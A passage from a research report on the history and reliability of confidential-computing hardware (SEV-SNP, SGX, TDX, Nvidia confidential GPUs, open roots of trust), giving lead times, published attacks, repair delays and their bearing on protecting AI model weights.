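| SNP first silicon, the repair for SEVered | early 2021 | about 4.5 | about 1 |
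| SNP general availability (Azure) | 2022 | about 6 | about 2.5 |
| First core break of SNP, with microcode fix | November 2023 | 7.3 | 3.8 |
| SNP dependable use, vendor's threat model | 2024 | about 8 | about 4.5 |
| Unmodified Linux can host SNP | September 2024 | 8.1 | 4.7 |
| Dependable use, state with physical access | not reached by November 2026 | more than 10.2 | more than 6.8 |

SEV on its own never reached dependable use, because researchers broke it two months after general availability and AMD never fixed the affected chips. The 2024 date for SNP does not account for ciphertext side channels, which AMD does not count as failures of its main promise.

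SNP is no longer dependable on Milan, because the theft of the root seed cannot be fixed. Its status on Zen 5 depends on which updates customers need to fix Mior. AMD lists SEV firmware dated August 2026, but it doesn't plan to send server makers the platform update until December. If customers need both, the two-year period restarts in December, and SNP on Zen 5 cannot be dependable before December 2028.

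SNP went from white paper to cloud customers in about two and a half years because it reused SEV's encryption engine, key management and Secure Processor. That is a reasonable estimate for adding a new protection to a chip that already has most of the components it needs, but the six years counted from SEV are a better estimate for hardware built from scratch.

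## Confidential GPUs, from the Graviton paper to rack-scale products

AMD SEV and Intel TDX protect only the main processor and its memory, so they don't stop whoever runs the server from reading a model's weights on the GPU. Nvidia's H100 was the first GPU on the market with a confidential mode. It went on sale in late 2022, but ordinary customers couldn't use the mode with supported software until April 2024, and then only with one GPU per virtual machine. Encrypted links between GPUs came with the next generation, Blackwell, and the first published tests of those links date from 2026.

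### How an H100 runs a protected job

Nertney (2023), in *Confidential Compute on NVIDIA Hopper H100*, a white paper from Nvidia, sets out the intended process. Gu, Valdez and colleagues (2025), in *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge*, reconstructed much of it from outside, at IBM Research and Ohio State University. A job goes like this:

1. The host switches the GPU into confidential mode and resets it. Firmware signed by Nvidia wipes the GPU's memory and sets up a firewall that keeps the host out of nearly all of it.
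2. The main processor starts a confidential virtual machine, using SEV-SNP or TDX, and hands it the GPU. Nvidia's driver loads inside the virtual machine.
3. The driver and the GPU agree on a shared secret that the host can't learn by watching the exchange. From this secret they derive a separate key for each kind of traffic, 44 keys in all on an H100.
4. The GPU signs a report of its firmware and settings. The signing key depends on a secret that Nvidia burned into the chip at the factory. Software in the virtual machine checks the signature, asks Nvidia whether it has revoked any of the certificates, and compares the report with Nvidia's approved values. Only then may programs use the GPU.
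5. The virtual machine encrypts the weights and the user's data and puts them in a staging buffer, a stretch of ordinary memory that the host can read too. It needs this detour because the main processor doesn't let the GPU into the virtual machine's private memory.
6. The GPU fetches the encrypted data, checks that nobody has changed it, and decrypts it into its protected memory. It calculates with readable numbers and encrypts the results before sending them back the same way.
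7. When the job ends, the host resets the GPU, which deletes the keys and wipes the memory.

Both sides count their messages and mix the count into the encryption. The same data therefore looks different each time it crosses, and an old message fails the check if an attacker resends it. The memory encryption in SEV-SNP and TDX, which the memory-bus attacks of 2025 exploited, has no such counter.

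The weights are readable in the GPU's own memory for as long as the model runs. Nvidia leaves this memory unencrypted because it is in the same package as the chip, where common physical tools can't reach it. Nertney puts "sophisticated" physical attacks out of scope. Opening and probing a chip package may well ruin the chip, but an attacker with a billion dollars can buy more chips to practise on.

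### Why the GPU is only as safe as the processor next to it

The weights are readable in the virtual machine's private memory before they reach the GPU. The virtual machine also runs the driver, holds the session keys and checks whether the GPU's report is acceptable. As Gu and colleagues note, any flaw in SEV-SNP or TDX that lets an attacker into the virtual machine also defeats the GPU's protection.

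A break in the main processor's security can also undermine the confidential GPU attached to it. When Nvidia announced general access to confidential computing on the H100, the first processor on its list of supported chips was AMD's Milan, whose root seed Shen and Qin later extracted. Someone with that seed can sign a false attestation report for the main processor and pair that processor with a genuine H100.

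Delays in the processors' software also held back use of the GPU. In July 2023, TDX was available only to selected customers, so early users mostly needed an AMD server. At general access, Nvidia still required patched versions of Linux and said that Linux 6.9 "should support" both host and guest, but the missing half of AMD's host code wasn't added until Linux 6.11, in September 2024.

### From a research prototype to a cloud service

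*Graviton* (Volos, Vaswani and Bruno, 2018) was the first well-known published design for a TEE on a GPU. On an ordinary GPU, the driver assigns memory to programs, so a malicious driver can map one customer's memory into another's program. Graviton sends the driver's memory requests through the GPU's command processor, which records who owns each piece of memory and refuses conflicting requests. AMD used a similar idea in SNP's ownership table. Graviton didn't change the GPU's cores or memory controller, because its design treated the memory inside the package as trusted.

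Volos and colleagues, at Microsoft Research and the University of Lisbon, had no chip with these features, so they emulated the new hardware in software, using Nvidia Titan cards. Programs that mostly calculate ran 17% to 33% slower, largely because of the encryption. They left side channels out of scope. In their 2020 paper *Telekine*, Hunt, Jia and colleagues criticised the GPU designs for this omission and demonstrated an attack.

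Researchers outside the chip companies could not take these designs much further. Mai, Zhao and colleagues (2023) built a TEE for GPUs purely in software because proposals that change the hardware "have a long lead time to deploy". Nvidia, which could change the hardware, began research around 2019. It did so because a single customer asked, according to *Confidential Computing for AI Workloads*, a Substack post by elsiejang1 based partly on an industry workshop.

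Nvidia already had some of the parts. It had checked the firmware on its GPUs since the V100, and later generations added encrypted firmware and a way to revoke old versions. In 2022 Microsoft offered a limited preview of confidential computing on Azure with Nvidia's A100, the generation before the H100, using a feature called Ampere Protected Memory. But Nvidia calls the H100 the "first ever GPU" to support confidential computing, so this section counts from that chip.

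Nvidia announced the H100 in March 2022. According to *Nvidia Hopper H100*, a page from the confidential-computing company Edgeless Systems, the chip reached the market in late 2022, and the first software support for its confidential mode came in July 2023. That release was early access, and Nertney told developers in a white paper to use it for "representative data and code only". General access followed in April 2024. Microsoft made confidential H100 machines generally available in two Azure regions on 24 September 2024 (Hande, 2024, *General Availability*). Azure was the first cloud provider to offer them, according to Su's post for Nvidia about the launch, *Now in General Availability*.

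Customers could try the chip's confidential mode about nine months after the chip went on sale, use it for real data after a year and a half, and rent it from a large cloud company after nearly two years. A year after Azure's launch, only Microsoft and Google offered the mode in production, according to *Confidential LLM Inference* (2025).

### One GPU per virtual machine

The 2023 white paper described using confidential mode with one GPU, several GPUs or a share of one. General access covered only single-GPU use.

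For an AI developer with a large model, this was close to useless. A standard H100 has 80 GB of memory. A trillion-parameter model takes up about 1 TB, so it needs at least 13 H100s, before counting the memory for users' conversations. Hande recommended Azure's machines for "small-to-medium sized models". OpenAI tested them with Whisper, a speech-to-text model.

Splitting the model over several virtual machines would not have helped much. GPUs that share a model constantly exchange results, normally over Nvidia's NVLink connections, which carry up to 900 GB per second on an H100. Between virtual machines, the results would have had to take the encrypted path between the main processor and the GPU, which carried about 4 GB per second, less than a two-hundredth as much. Training would have slowed down even more than serving, since it uses thousands of GPUs that exchange data at every step.

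In early 2025 Nvidia released software for a compromise called Protected PCIe. A customer gets all of a server's GPUs, and the hardware encrypts traffic between them and the main processor but leaves traffic between the GPUs unencrypted for speed. This protects reasonably well against a malicious administrator, who can't easily read the links between GPUs from software, but does little against someone who can attach equipment to those links.

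### What confidential mode costs in speed

Asad and Grunseid ran the most careful comparison in *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026). They used one Intel server with eight Blackwell B200 GPUs and ran each test with and without protection on the same disks and GPUs.

| Work | Loss of speed |
|---|---|
| Serving a 229-billion-parameter model on four GPUs | about 1.5% |
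| Serving the same model on eight GPUs | about 3% |
| Serving from one GPU, standard software | 35–39% |
| Serving from one GPU, patched software | under 1% |
| Training on eight GPUs | 10–13% |

The GPU calculates as fast with protection on as with it off, but each instruction takes about 12 microseconds longer to send. In one test, a program that sent 181 instructions for every step of its answer took 2.4 times as long with protection on. Bundling all 181 into a single package reduced the difference to 4%.

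Other measurements show larger slowdowns. *Benchmarking Confidential GPU Inference on NVIDIA H100 under Intel TDX* (2026) found that users of a single H100 waited about 21% longer with a small model and 27–30% longer with a larger one. Yin and Wang (2026), in *The Serialized Bridge*, measured a 13% to 27% loss of throughput on Blackwell's B300. Loading a 120-billion-parameter model took 287 seconds with the default software and 8.4 seconds with their own.

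These results are compatible, since Yin and Wang also traced the loss to traffic between the virtual machine and the GPU. In one test, a different scheduling setting cut the loss to about 1%. Most of their figures come from single runs, and both teams work for companies in the confidential-computing business, but they published settings that others can check. Speed is no longer a good reason to leave a served model unprotected, provided somebody tunes the settings. Speed still matters for training, where a 10% loss on a $100 million run is $10 million.

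### Blackwell and the links between GPUs

Nvidia announced Blackwell in March 2024 and promised encrypted NVLink. The first Blackwell chips shipped around the end of that year. In September 2025, *Confidential LLM Inference* still found no cloud provider offering the B100, a Blackwell chip, in confidential mode.

By May 2026, Nvidia's documentation listed confidential groups of one, two, four or eight GPUs as supported. Yin and Wang tested a group of two and measured 510 GB per second between the GPUs with NVLink encryption on. They also ran two such groups for two customers on the same server, and each customer saw only its own GPUs. They got a group of four to start but not to run calculations, and a bug in the host's software stopped them from testing eight. A month later, Asad and Grunseid used all eight GPUs.

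Eight B200s have about 1.4 TB of usable memory, enough for a trillion-parameter model. Blackwell is therefore the first generation on which a developer can serve a very large model in full confidential mode, roughly two years after that mode became generally available on the H100.

Attestation still doesn't let customers check Fabric Manager, the host program that configures the switches connecting the GPUs, or the routes it sets. Yin and Wang say that customers must trust the host with this configuration, which they would not have to do with a single GPU. Encryption should keep misdirected traffic unreadable, but nobody has published a test of this protection under attack.

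Sources disagree about whether Blackwell encrypts the GPU's own memory. *Confidential LLM Inference* says it does. Yin and Wang say that a firewall protects the memory and that the contents are unencrypted, but they rely on Gu and colleagues, who studied the H100. In Yin and Wang's own tests of the B300, calculations ran at full speed, which fits their account, but a memory access test ran 9% slower. The memory is probably protected by a firewall and unencrypted, but a developer who needs protection against physical attack should get written confirmation from Nvidia of whether it is encrypted.

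### Rack-scale protection and the state of each product

Frontier training uses far more than one server with eight GPUs. Asad and Grunseid did not measure traffic between servers, but said confidential mode makes communication between them structurally harder.

In January 2026 Nvidia announced its next step, Vera Rubin, a rack of 72 Rubin GPUs with Nvidia's own Vera processors. The company said it would be the first system to extend confidential computing across a whole rack, including the links between processors. Experience with the H100 suggests that the date will remain uncertain until the software is released.

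| Product | Announced | Usable with supported software | Tested by outsiders |
|---|---|---|---|
| H100, one GPU | March 2022 | April 2024 | Speed and parts of the security |
| Blackwell, up to eight GPUs | March 2024 | May 2026 at the latest | Speed, and separation of two customers |
| Vera Rubin, 72 GPUs | January 2026 | Unconfirmed | Unconfirmed |

Protecting an entire rack would still not be enough for a training run spread over hundreds of racks, because the links between racks would need separate protection.

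### Direct access to private memory, and other makers' chips

The staging buffer is a makeshift solution that slows transfers and requires programmers to make sure that all sensitive data passing through it is encrypted. The industry plans to replace it with the TEE Device Interface Security Protocol (TDISP). Under TDISP, the main processor first checks the identity and firmware of a device such as a GPU, and the hardware encrypts the link between them. Once the virtual machine has accepted the device, the device can read and write private memory directly.

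AMD and Intel published their versions, SEV-TIO and TDX Connect, in 2023. Linux 6.19, released in February 2026, added initial support for the encrypted link and the identity check, and later versions are expected to add more. Gu and colleagues report that, according to the notes for Nvidia's driver 590, both the H100's generation and Blackwell still use the staging buffer. After about three years, customers have specifications and part of the operating system support but can't yet use TDISP with these GPUs.

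AMD's own AI accelerators depend more heavily on TDISP because they have no TEE of their own. elsiejang1 describes them as joining the virtual machine's protected area through SEV-TIO. At the October 2025 workshop, a Google representative confirmed that its TPU AI chips did not support confidential computing and said that more demand might lead the company to plan it. Google DeepMind had included TPUs with confidential computing in its highest security level in May 2024. Public documents described no equivalent to Nvidia's confidential computing mode for Amazon's Trainium either. Anthropic uses chips from Nvidia, Google and Amazon, and a thief needs only one copy of the weights, so the weights are only as secure as they are on the least protected chip.

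### What outside researchers have examined

Gu and colleagues first published the most thorough independent analysis in July 2025, more than a year after general access. They spent much of their effort finding out how the system works, because Nvidia has published few specifications and most of the software is closed.

Researchers first tried to read all 4.2 million positions in the GPU's control registers, which a host can normally read. Confidential mode cut the share that returned real values from 7.9% to 0.02%, leaving 1,042 readable. Nvidia hasn't said publicly what most of these do.

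The researchers then examined six routes between the virtual machine and the GPU. Nvidia encrypts the content of the driver's commands but not their headers, so a malicious host can follow the commands and might be able to repeat, reorder or drop some. The host can also infer something about a transfer's size from how long it takes. When the driver sends the GPU a command to wipe memory, the host can read the command and tamper with the signal that reports completion. None of this exposed a model's weights, so it isn't a core break. The researchers reported their findings to Nvidia and recommended encrypting the headers too.

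The sixth route is the one that carries the weights, and it runs through closed software that the researchers could not inspect. They could see it fetch the right keys, but could only reason about what it should do with them. Asad and Grunseid later supplied some of the missing evidence while studying speed. They moved 8.25 GiB of data out of a GPU and counted 8.44 GiB passing through the decryption routine, so the software does encrypt bulk data on its way out, though it could still contain a mistake in how it does so.

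Nvidia lets customers divide one GPU into isolated parts. *PAGE404* (2026) found that on Nvidia's Grace Hopper chip, these parts share hardware in ways that weaken the isolation. The reviewers pointed out that the study did not recover a language model's inputs or outputs. A developer can avoid the problem by giving its model whole GPUs.

This is very little scrutiny compared with what SGX received, so the absence of a published break in the GPU itself says correspondingly less.

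### The measured lead times

Whether confidential GPUs have reached dependable use depends on whether Nvidia is held to a goal that Nertney's white paper lists for the H100, that devices attached to the memory bus "cannot leak data or code". TEE.fail used such a device and led to forged GPU attestation. By Nvidia's goal it is an unrepaired core break, even though AMD and Intel had excluded such attacks. If the memory bus is treated as the processor makers' responsibility, the GPU alone reached dependable use in April 2026.

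| Milestone | Date | Years after H100 announcement | Years after Graviton |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier academic research (Graviton) | October 2018 | 3.4 before | 0 |
| Proposal (H100 announcement) | March 2022 | 0 | 3.4 |
| First silicon | late 2022 | about 0.6 | about 4 |
| Early access | July 2023 | 1.3 | 4.8 |
| General availability, one GPU | April 2024 | 2.1 | 5.5 |
| General availability on Azure | September 2024 | 2.5 | 6.0 |
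| Encrypted links between GPUs, supported | May 2026 at the latest | at most 4.2 | at most 7.6 |
| Dependable use, GPU alone, memory bus excluded | April 2026 | 4.1 | 7.5 |
| Dependable use, Nvidia's stated goals | not reached by October 2026 | more than 4.6 | about 8 or more |
| Dependable use, state with physical access | not reached by October 2026 | more than 4.6 | about 8 or more |

The last two rows are censored cases, as are two technologies the table leaves out. TDISP on Nvidia's GPUs is at about three years, counting from the AMD and Intel specifications. Confidential computing on Google's TPUs has no public start date to count from. Vera Rubin's rack-scale mode has a start date of January 2026 and no confirmed end.

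When Nvidia announced the feature, it was already built into a chip that was months from sale, and general availability took another 2.1 years. Nvidia's research had started around 2019, so protecting one GPU took about five years in total, and protecting eight GPUs together took up to seven.

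## How long breaks take to repair

How long a repair takes depends mostly on which part of the product has to change. AMD fixed StackWarp before the attack became public, but it never fixed SEVered on chips that customers already owned.

### Four places to make a fix

| Where the fix goes | Who makes it | Typical delay after publication |
|---|---|---|
| Application | The program's developer | Often none |
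| Firmware or microcode | The chip maker, then the makers of motherboards | About two months |
| Attestation keys | The chip maker | About four months, from one well-documented case |
| New silicon | The chip maker | About three years or more |

The full paper behind sgx.fail (van Schaik, Seto and colleagues, *SoK*) divides the known attacks on SGX by who has to stop them. Application developers have to fix bugs in their own enclaves and stop most leaks through access patterns, which they can do without waiting for anyone else. Intel has to stop attacks like Foreshadow that read an enclave's memory directly. The paper cites a study of software flaws in general, which found that 78.8% had a fix by the day they became public.

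A microcode fix for SGX takes more steps to deliver because SGX treats the operating system as hostile and can't rely on it to install the update. Intel instead sends the microcode to motherboard manufacturers, who put it in a BIOS update. A bad BIOS update can ruin a motherboard, so the manufacturers have to test it on each product separately.

After the owner installs the update, a remote customer still needs to tell a patched machine from an unpatched one. The update raises the chip's security version number, and the chip derives new attestation keys from that number. Intel's attestation service must then stop treating the older version as up to date. Intel often delays this step because taking it immediately would lock out every customer whose motherboard maker hasn't released an update yet.

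New silicon is slowest. Customers waited almost three years for the chips that stopped SEVered, and more than three for ciphertext hiding after CipherLeaks.

### One break from report to repair

The time a flaw leaves customers exposed has two parts:

exposure = time from report to fix + time from fix to installation

ÆPIC Leak, the 2022 attack that read old data from Intel's newer processors, has unusually good dates. According to sgx.fail, its discoverers told Intel on 5 December 2021, and the flaw became public on 9 August 2022. Intel began to require the patch for attestation on 29 November. If the fix was ready on the day of publication, the sum is:

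247 days + 112 days = 359 days

Van Schaik and colleagues list the microcode under the last quarter of 2022, so the fix may have arrived later than that. A later fix would move some days from the second part to the first without changing the total.

The 359-day figure applies only to some machines. Popular servers and desktops did not get the change until January 2023, about 13 months after the report. Intel had planned it for 7 March 2023, which would have been 15 months, and moved the date up only after van Schaik and colleagues reported what they had managed to do in the meantime.

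The formula counts from when someone reports the flaw, so it gives a minimum for how long attackers could exploit it. Intel's Ice Lake servers had been on sale for eight months when the flaw was reported, and a state that found it first would also have had those months to exploit it.

### The SGX.Fail survey of motherboard makers

To measure how long Intel's fixes took to reach customers, Van Schaik and colleagues downloaded every BIOS update they could find from ASRock, Dell, Gigabyte, HP, Lenovo and MSI. Release notes were often unhelpful, so they searched the update files for microcode. They found about 173,000 microcode updates, of which some 5,300 were the first to fix a known SGX flaw on a particular product.

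The researchers chose six flaws that Intel disclosed between 2018 and 2020, including Foreshadow, and counted the days from each public disclosure to the first BIOS update containing the right microcode. HP was the fastest, covering half of its patched products within 25 days. Lenovo took 125 days to cover half of its patched products. The median across the six makers was 52 days.

These figures understate how long repairs take because they leave out products for which the researchers found no patch. Some of those products may have received one, since manufacturers sometimes delete old updates, but others probably never did. The survey also measured only when an update became available, and many owners never install BIOS updates.

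Updates in general took longer than security fixes. The median delay after new microcode first appeared in any maker's BIOS was 61 days for Intel and 98 for AMD. Lenovo's figure for AMD was 1,043 days, though the researchers suspected that their method had exaggerated it.

Microsoft was quicker with some of the same flaws, distributing fixes through Windows within a week for three of the six and in 50 to 83 days for the others. Windows loads microcode too late during start-up to change the keys used by SGX's older attestation protocol, so a machine patched this way was safer but still failed attestation. Intel has since added a way for operating systems to complete the update on machines that use the newer protocol.

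### Two services caught in the gap

Secret Network, the blockchain whose master key the researchers extracted, used Intel's attestation service to check whether new machines' enclaves were running on up-to-date systems. Two months after ÆPIC Leak became public, the service still approved unpatched machines. The researchers bought an ordinary HP server with a vulnerable chip and joined the network.

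The researchers warned Secret Network's developers on 1 October 2022, and three days later the developers stopped new machines from joining. By then, the network had been open to attack for 56 days since the vulnerability was published. Anyone who joined with a vulnerable machine in that time received an encrypted copy of the master key and could extract it even after the freeze. The developers estimated that 4% of registered machines were potentially vulnerable, according to sgx.fail, but an attacker could have prepared without appearing in that count.

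The researchers stole an attestation key from an unpatched machine, which let them run the enclave of PowerDVD, the Blu-ray player, as an ordinary program. The company's server accepted the program as genuine and sent it the disc keys. Rejecting unpatched machines would have permanently excluded some customers. Van Schaik and colleagues list Skylake, the first processor generation with SGX, as already out of support when Downfall became public in 2023.

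An AI developer is in a better position than either service because it controls its own servers and can install a BIOS update within days. Its key service can also refuse unpatched machines before the chip maker requires it to. But the developer would then have to do without those machines until the server maker released an update, and losing most of its computing for 52 days would be expensive. The developer would be strongly tempted to keep trusting unpatched machines, as PowerDVD did.

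### The memory-bus attacks of 2025

In autumn 2025, researchers published three attacks that no firmware update can fully prevent. Each uses an interposer, a small circuit board placed between a memory module and its slot.

| Attack | Memory | Products attacked | Cost of equipment | What the attacker can do |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WireTap | DDR4 | Intel SGX | Under $1,000 | Read secrets, including an attestation key |
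| Battering RAM | DDR4 | Intel SGX, AMD SEV-SNP | About $50 | Redirect, alter and replay encrypted data |
| TEE.fail | DDR5 | Intel SGX and TDX, AMD SEV-SNP | Under $1,000 | Read secrets and forge attestation |

The WireTap device reads data without altering it. SecurityWeek's *WireTap Attack Breaks Intel SGX Security* reports that researchers at Georgia Tech and Purdue University built it from second-hand electronics and stole the key that SGX uses to prove it is genuine.

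The BadRAM attack made a memory module report a false size, and Intel and AMD responded by checking for duplicate addresses when the server starts. Battering RAM, a later attack, instead interferes with the traffic between the processor and memory. According to the researchers' website, quoted by The Hacker News (2025), its interposer behaves normally during start-up, passes the check and only then begins redirecting addresses. KU Leuven, the Belgian university where most of the team works, says the attacker needs only limited physical access to the motherboard.

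TEE.fail extended WireTap to DDR5, the memory in current servers. Chuang, Seto and colleagues describe in *Poster* how they took an attestation key from a fully updated Intel machine. With that key, they could sign false reports for both SGX and TDX and run the supposedly protected programs without protection. They could also present a genuine Nvidia attestation from a different computer as their own, so a customer would have believed that a job was running on a confidential GPU.

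They tried this on real services. BuilderNet, part of the Ethereum blockchain system, uses TDX to stop its operators from exploiting users' trades. A malicious operator could have read BuilderNet's secrets and traded ahead of users without being noticed. The team also obtained Secret Network's master key, this time directly from the enclave's memory. On AMD's Zen 5 chips, they recovered signing keys from a standard encryption library. Ciphertext hiding did not help because it has no effect on a device attached to the wires.

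All three attacks depend on the same weakness as CipherLeaks, which is that the same data at the same address always produces the same ciphertext. An attacker who can read memory traffic can tell when a value repeats, which is enough to recover a key if the program's reads depend on that key. If the attacker can also alter the traffic, they can replace a block with an older one, and the processor will decrypt it as if it were current. The original SGX included a number in the encryption that changed with every write, but Intel dropped this to protect far more memory.

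### Who is responsible for physical security

Intel and AMD both replied that such attacks were outside their threat models. Intel pointed to a paper that had already excluded them in 2021, when the company brought SGX to large servers. It did not plan to issue a CVE, an entry in the public catalogue of security flaws, and told customers to find out who physically controls the machines they trust.

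Chuang and colleagues give an answer close to Schneier's. They accept that server TEEs are designed on the assumption that the data centre is honest, but point out that many services use TEEs to avoid trusting whoever runs the machine. Blockchain networks are the extreme case, since anyone can join with a server at home.

Schwarz and Gruss describe the original SGX as designed to withstand an attacker who reads or modifies the memory chips. Intel narrowed that promise when it dropped the stronger encryption, but it kept the SGX name. The servers in these attacks came after the change, so Intel is right that it never promised they would resist such attacks, but customers who knew the earlier version had good reason to expect that protection.

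For AI weights, I agree with the researchers about what the product should do, because SL5 assumes an attacker who can reach the hardware. Even a developer that owns its building and keeps strangers out can't rule out a bribed technician or a memory module altered before delivery.

The available workarounds rely on trusted operators controlling the machines. Some services now check that a server is in a known cloud data centre or accept only processors on an approved list. *TEE Anchor* (2026) proposes that organisations vouch for their machines. These measures would stop a hobbyist with a server at home but would do little against an insider at an approved data centre, because the machine would stay approved after they installed an interposer.

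### When a redesigned memory engine could ship

Microcode cannot change the memory encryption engine, but Intel's 5th-generation Xeon and some Xeon 6 chips offer a partial defence, an integrity mode that makes attacks like Battering RAM harder. Owners of the 3rd-generation Xeons that the team attacked can't use it. Intel confirms that TEE.fail also affects the newer chips, and does not claim that the integrity mode stops it.

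Software could make repeated data look different by adding a changing counter before the processor encrypts it. A comment on Schneier on Security quotes a version that pairs every 64 bits of data with a 64-bit counter, which would double the memory a program needs.

Hardware designers have two better options, both listed in *BadRAM* (De Meulemeester, Wilke and colleagues, 2025). One is stronger encryption, which the paper describes as "Abandoned by Intel, AMD, and Arm". The other is memory built into the same package as the processor, as in confidential GPUs. This removes the exposed wires, but it limits how much memory a machine can have and makes the memory hard to replace.

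Intel's and AMD's statements on these attacks don't announce a new encryption engine or give a date for one. *TEE Anchor*, published in September 2026, calls waiting for a robust hardware fix unrealistic. Earlier cases suggest rough dates. If a company began a new processor design after TEE.fail became public in October 2025 and took five years, the first chips would arrive in late 2030. If it had just started a design without the new engine, the change might have to wait for the following design and arrive in 2033. A company that already had a solution under way, as AMD did when SEVered appeared, might release chips with it in late 2028. Cloud customers would probably have to wait at least another year after the chips went on sale.

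### Unsound designs or ordinary growing pains

One explanation for the repeated breaks is that the basic design is unsound, so attackers just move to another flaw after each repair. Another is that security hardware matures through public attacks. Schwarz and Gruss lean towards the second, and point out that work on SGX helped researchers discover Spectre and flaws in ordinary cloud machines, which led to fixes for everyone.

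If the hardware is maturing, later attacks should need more access or more skill than earlier ones, and some do. Plundervolt used software to disturb a processor's voltage. After Intel locked that control, VoltPillager (2021) got a similar result, but only by attaching equipment to the machine. BadRAM needed one-time access to a memory module, while the later Battering RAM needed a custom device that stayed in the server.

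The newer Intel chips also look better. Van Schaik and colleagues list ten attacks that leak an enclave's data or disturb its calculations and that Intel took responsibility for fixing. Nine affected Skylake, from 2015, but only three affected Rocket Lake, from 2021. The comparison favors Rocket Lake, because researchers developed most of those attacks before it existed. One of the three, ÆPIC Leak, exploited a flaw that Skylake did not have.

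Some attacks have instead become possible without physical access. Researchers needed physical access to extract the root seeds from AMD's chips in 2021, but five years later Shen and Qin extracted them from Milan chips with software alone. Mior, the attack on SNP's ownership table, doesn't need physical access either.

Memory-bus attacks have become cheaper and more damaging. The attack in Lee, Jung and colleagues' 2020 paper, *An Off-Chip Attack on Hardware Enclaves via the Memory Bus*, revealed which addresses an enclave used but not what it stored there. Chuang and colleagues, who say earlier work put the cost of such equipment at around $170,000, extracted keys with a setup that cost less than $1,000. Part of the fall in cost reflects an inflated earlier estimate, but they were able to extract keys because servers use weaker encryption.

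The evidence supports the view that Intel's defences against software attacks are maturing, though slowly. AMD's record is too mixed to show the same trend. Server memory encryption is unsound by design against physical attacks, so more testing will not fix it. A fix would require a manufacturer to accept the drawbacks of a stronger design.

The low price of TEE.fail matters less to an AI developer than the press has suggested, because an intelligence service could easily have spent $170,000 in 2021, when Intel's first servers with the weaker encryption went on sale.

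## What has made security hardware arrive faster or slower

TPMs, SGX, SEV and confidential GPUs all reached customers, so they are poor evidence about delays that end a project. They also differ in too many ways to show which cause of delay matters most. Other security hardware, including a feature that Intel built into its processors and withdrew about four years later, provides better evidence on both points.

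### One company or several

Apple's Secure Enclave is a small processor inside the iPhone's main chip that protects keys and fingerprint data. Despite the name, it has little in common with an SGX enclave. The Eclectic Light Company's *A brief history of the Secure Enclave* (2025) dates Apple's patents on it from 2012 and the first chip to September 2013, when the A7 went on sale in the iPhone 5s. That gap understates how long the work took, because Apple had no reason to publish anything early.

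Apple designs the chip, the phone and the operating system, so it could add security hardware without anyone else's agreement. This control also helped it fix flaws. In July 2020 hackers claimed to have found a permanent flaw in the Secure Enclave of every chip from the A7 to the A11, but Apple had already fixed the design from the A12 onwards, according to The Loop (2020).

Amazon's Nitro moves sensitive parts of running a cloud server, such as handling customers' network traffic, from the main processor to separate cards. Amazon moved networking first, in 2013, and had the full system in place on a new type of server by November 2017. The full system took four years even though Amazon didn't need anyone's permission, but Amazon could use each piece as soon as it was ready.

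Amazon doesn't control every chip in its data centres. It is putting its own network cards into Nvidia's 72-GPU racks (Petrie and Aarne, 2025, *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*), but it can't redesign the GPUs, which hold the model weights in readable form.

Caliptra is an open design for a root of trust that chip makers can build into their own processors, GPUs and storage devices. AMD, Google, Microsoft and Nvidia announced it on 18 October 2022 (Larabel 2022, *AMD, Google, Microsoft & NVIDIA Announce "Caliptra" Open-Source Root of Trust*). Version 1.0 followed in February 2024, according to *Caliptra* (2025), a presentation by CHIPS Alliance, which manages the project. An early product, a server management chip from ASPEED, appeared at a trade fair in mid-2025 (ServeTheHome, *This is the ASPEED AST2700 Next-Gen BMC*).

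Caliptra's four founders, who are competitors, finished a first version in 16 months, about as long as the TPM alliance took with a steering committee that had to agree unanimously. Caliptra's founders decide major technical questions by a three-quarters vote, so three of them can overrule the fourth. They also kept the scope small to make agreement easier. Outside review started before the design was final, when Microsoft hired a security company to examine version 0.9 in August and September 2023 (NCC Group's *Caliptra Security Assessment* (2023)).

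Putting the design into products took longer than agreeing on it. When Shah (2024) reported on version 1.0 in *Chip Giants Finalize Specs Baking Security Into Silicon*, the first chips were due on the market in 2026. Each manufacturer had to fit Caliptra into its own design, and EE World's *Side-channel protection meets open-source silicon trust* points out that an open specification doesn't get a chip through certification or into production. ABI Research's *How Open-Source Frameworks Are Quietly Displacing Proprietary Security IP Blocks* says that founders Nvidia and AMD want to keep both Caliptra and their own designs available.

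OpenTitan, another open root of trust, took longer than Caliptra even though one company did much to drive it. Google started the project with the non-profit lowRISC and other partners in 2018, according to EP&T's *First open-source silicon project reaches commercial availability* (2024), and made it public in 2019. The partners announced "commercial availability" in February 2024, but a year later the chips were available only for laboratory testing and evaluation (CNX Software's *Nuvoton introduces the first security chip based on OpenTitan* (2025)). The chips reached customers in Chromebooks in March 2026, more than six years after the project became public. Google's *OpenTitan shipping in production* (2026) puts the whole effort at seven years.

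OpenTitan's partners had to develop a complete chip and a way of building open-source hardware to commercial standards. Caliptra is only a block inside other companies' chips, and its designers are adapting some of OpenTitan's parts. Reuse also helped AMD produce SNP quickly. Involving several firms seems to add a little over a year at the start, which is much less than the delay from having no earlier design to build on.

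### Hardware that waits for software

Security hardware can be withdrawn when software doesn't adopt it, as happened with Intel's memory protection extensions (MPX). Intel announced MPX in 2013, began selling chips with it in 2015, and listed it as removed in 2019. *Gutting Out Intel MPX Support To Be Finished Up* (Larabel, 2020) reported that Linux would drop its remaining MPX support in version 5.6.

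MPX was a defence against one of the commonest programming errors, reading or writing past the end of a piece of memory. The compiler, which turns a programmer's code into instructions for the processor, recorded the limits of each piece. It then added instructions to check every access:

lower limit ≤ address ≤ upper limit

MPX protected a program only if its developer recompiled it with a compiler that supported the feature. Hansen, an Intel engineer, told Linux developers in a message, *x86* (2019), that the widely used compiler GCC was about to drop its support for MPX. Linux was the only mainstream operating system that had ever supported MPX widely. Few developers used the feature, so compiler and operating system makers had little reason to maintain it.

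MPX also had technical faults. *Intel MPX Explained* (2017), an independent study, found that it did not detect when a program used memory it had already released, and that in multithreaded programs it could miss real errors and report false ones. Better software support might have kept MPX in use for longer, but it would not have fixed these faults.

Arm, whose designs are in most phones, took a different approach with memory tagging. The processor gives each piece of memory a small number, called a tag, and puts the same number in the pointer that a program uses to reach it. If the two numbers don't match, the processor stops the program. Releasing memory can change its tag, so tagging also catches some of the errors that MPX missed. Arm's four-bit tags have only 16 possible values, so a wrong pointer with a random tag still gets through about once in 16 attempts.

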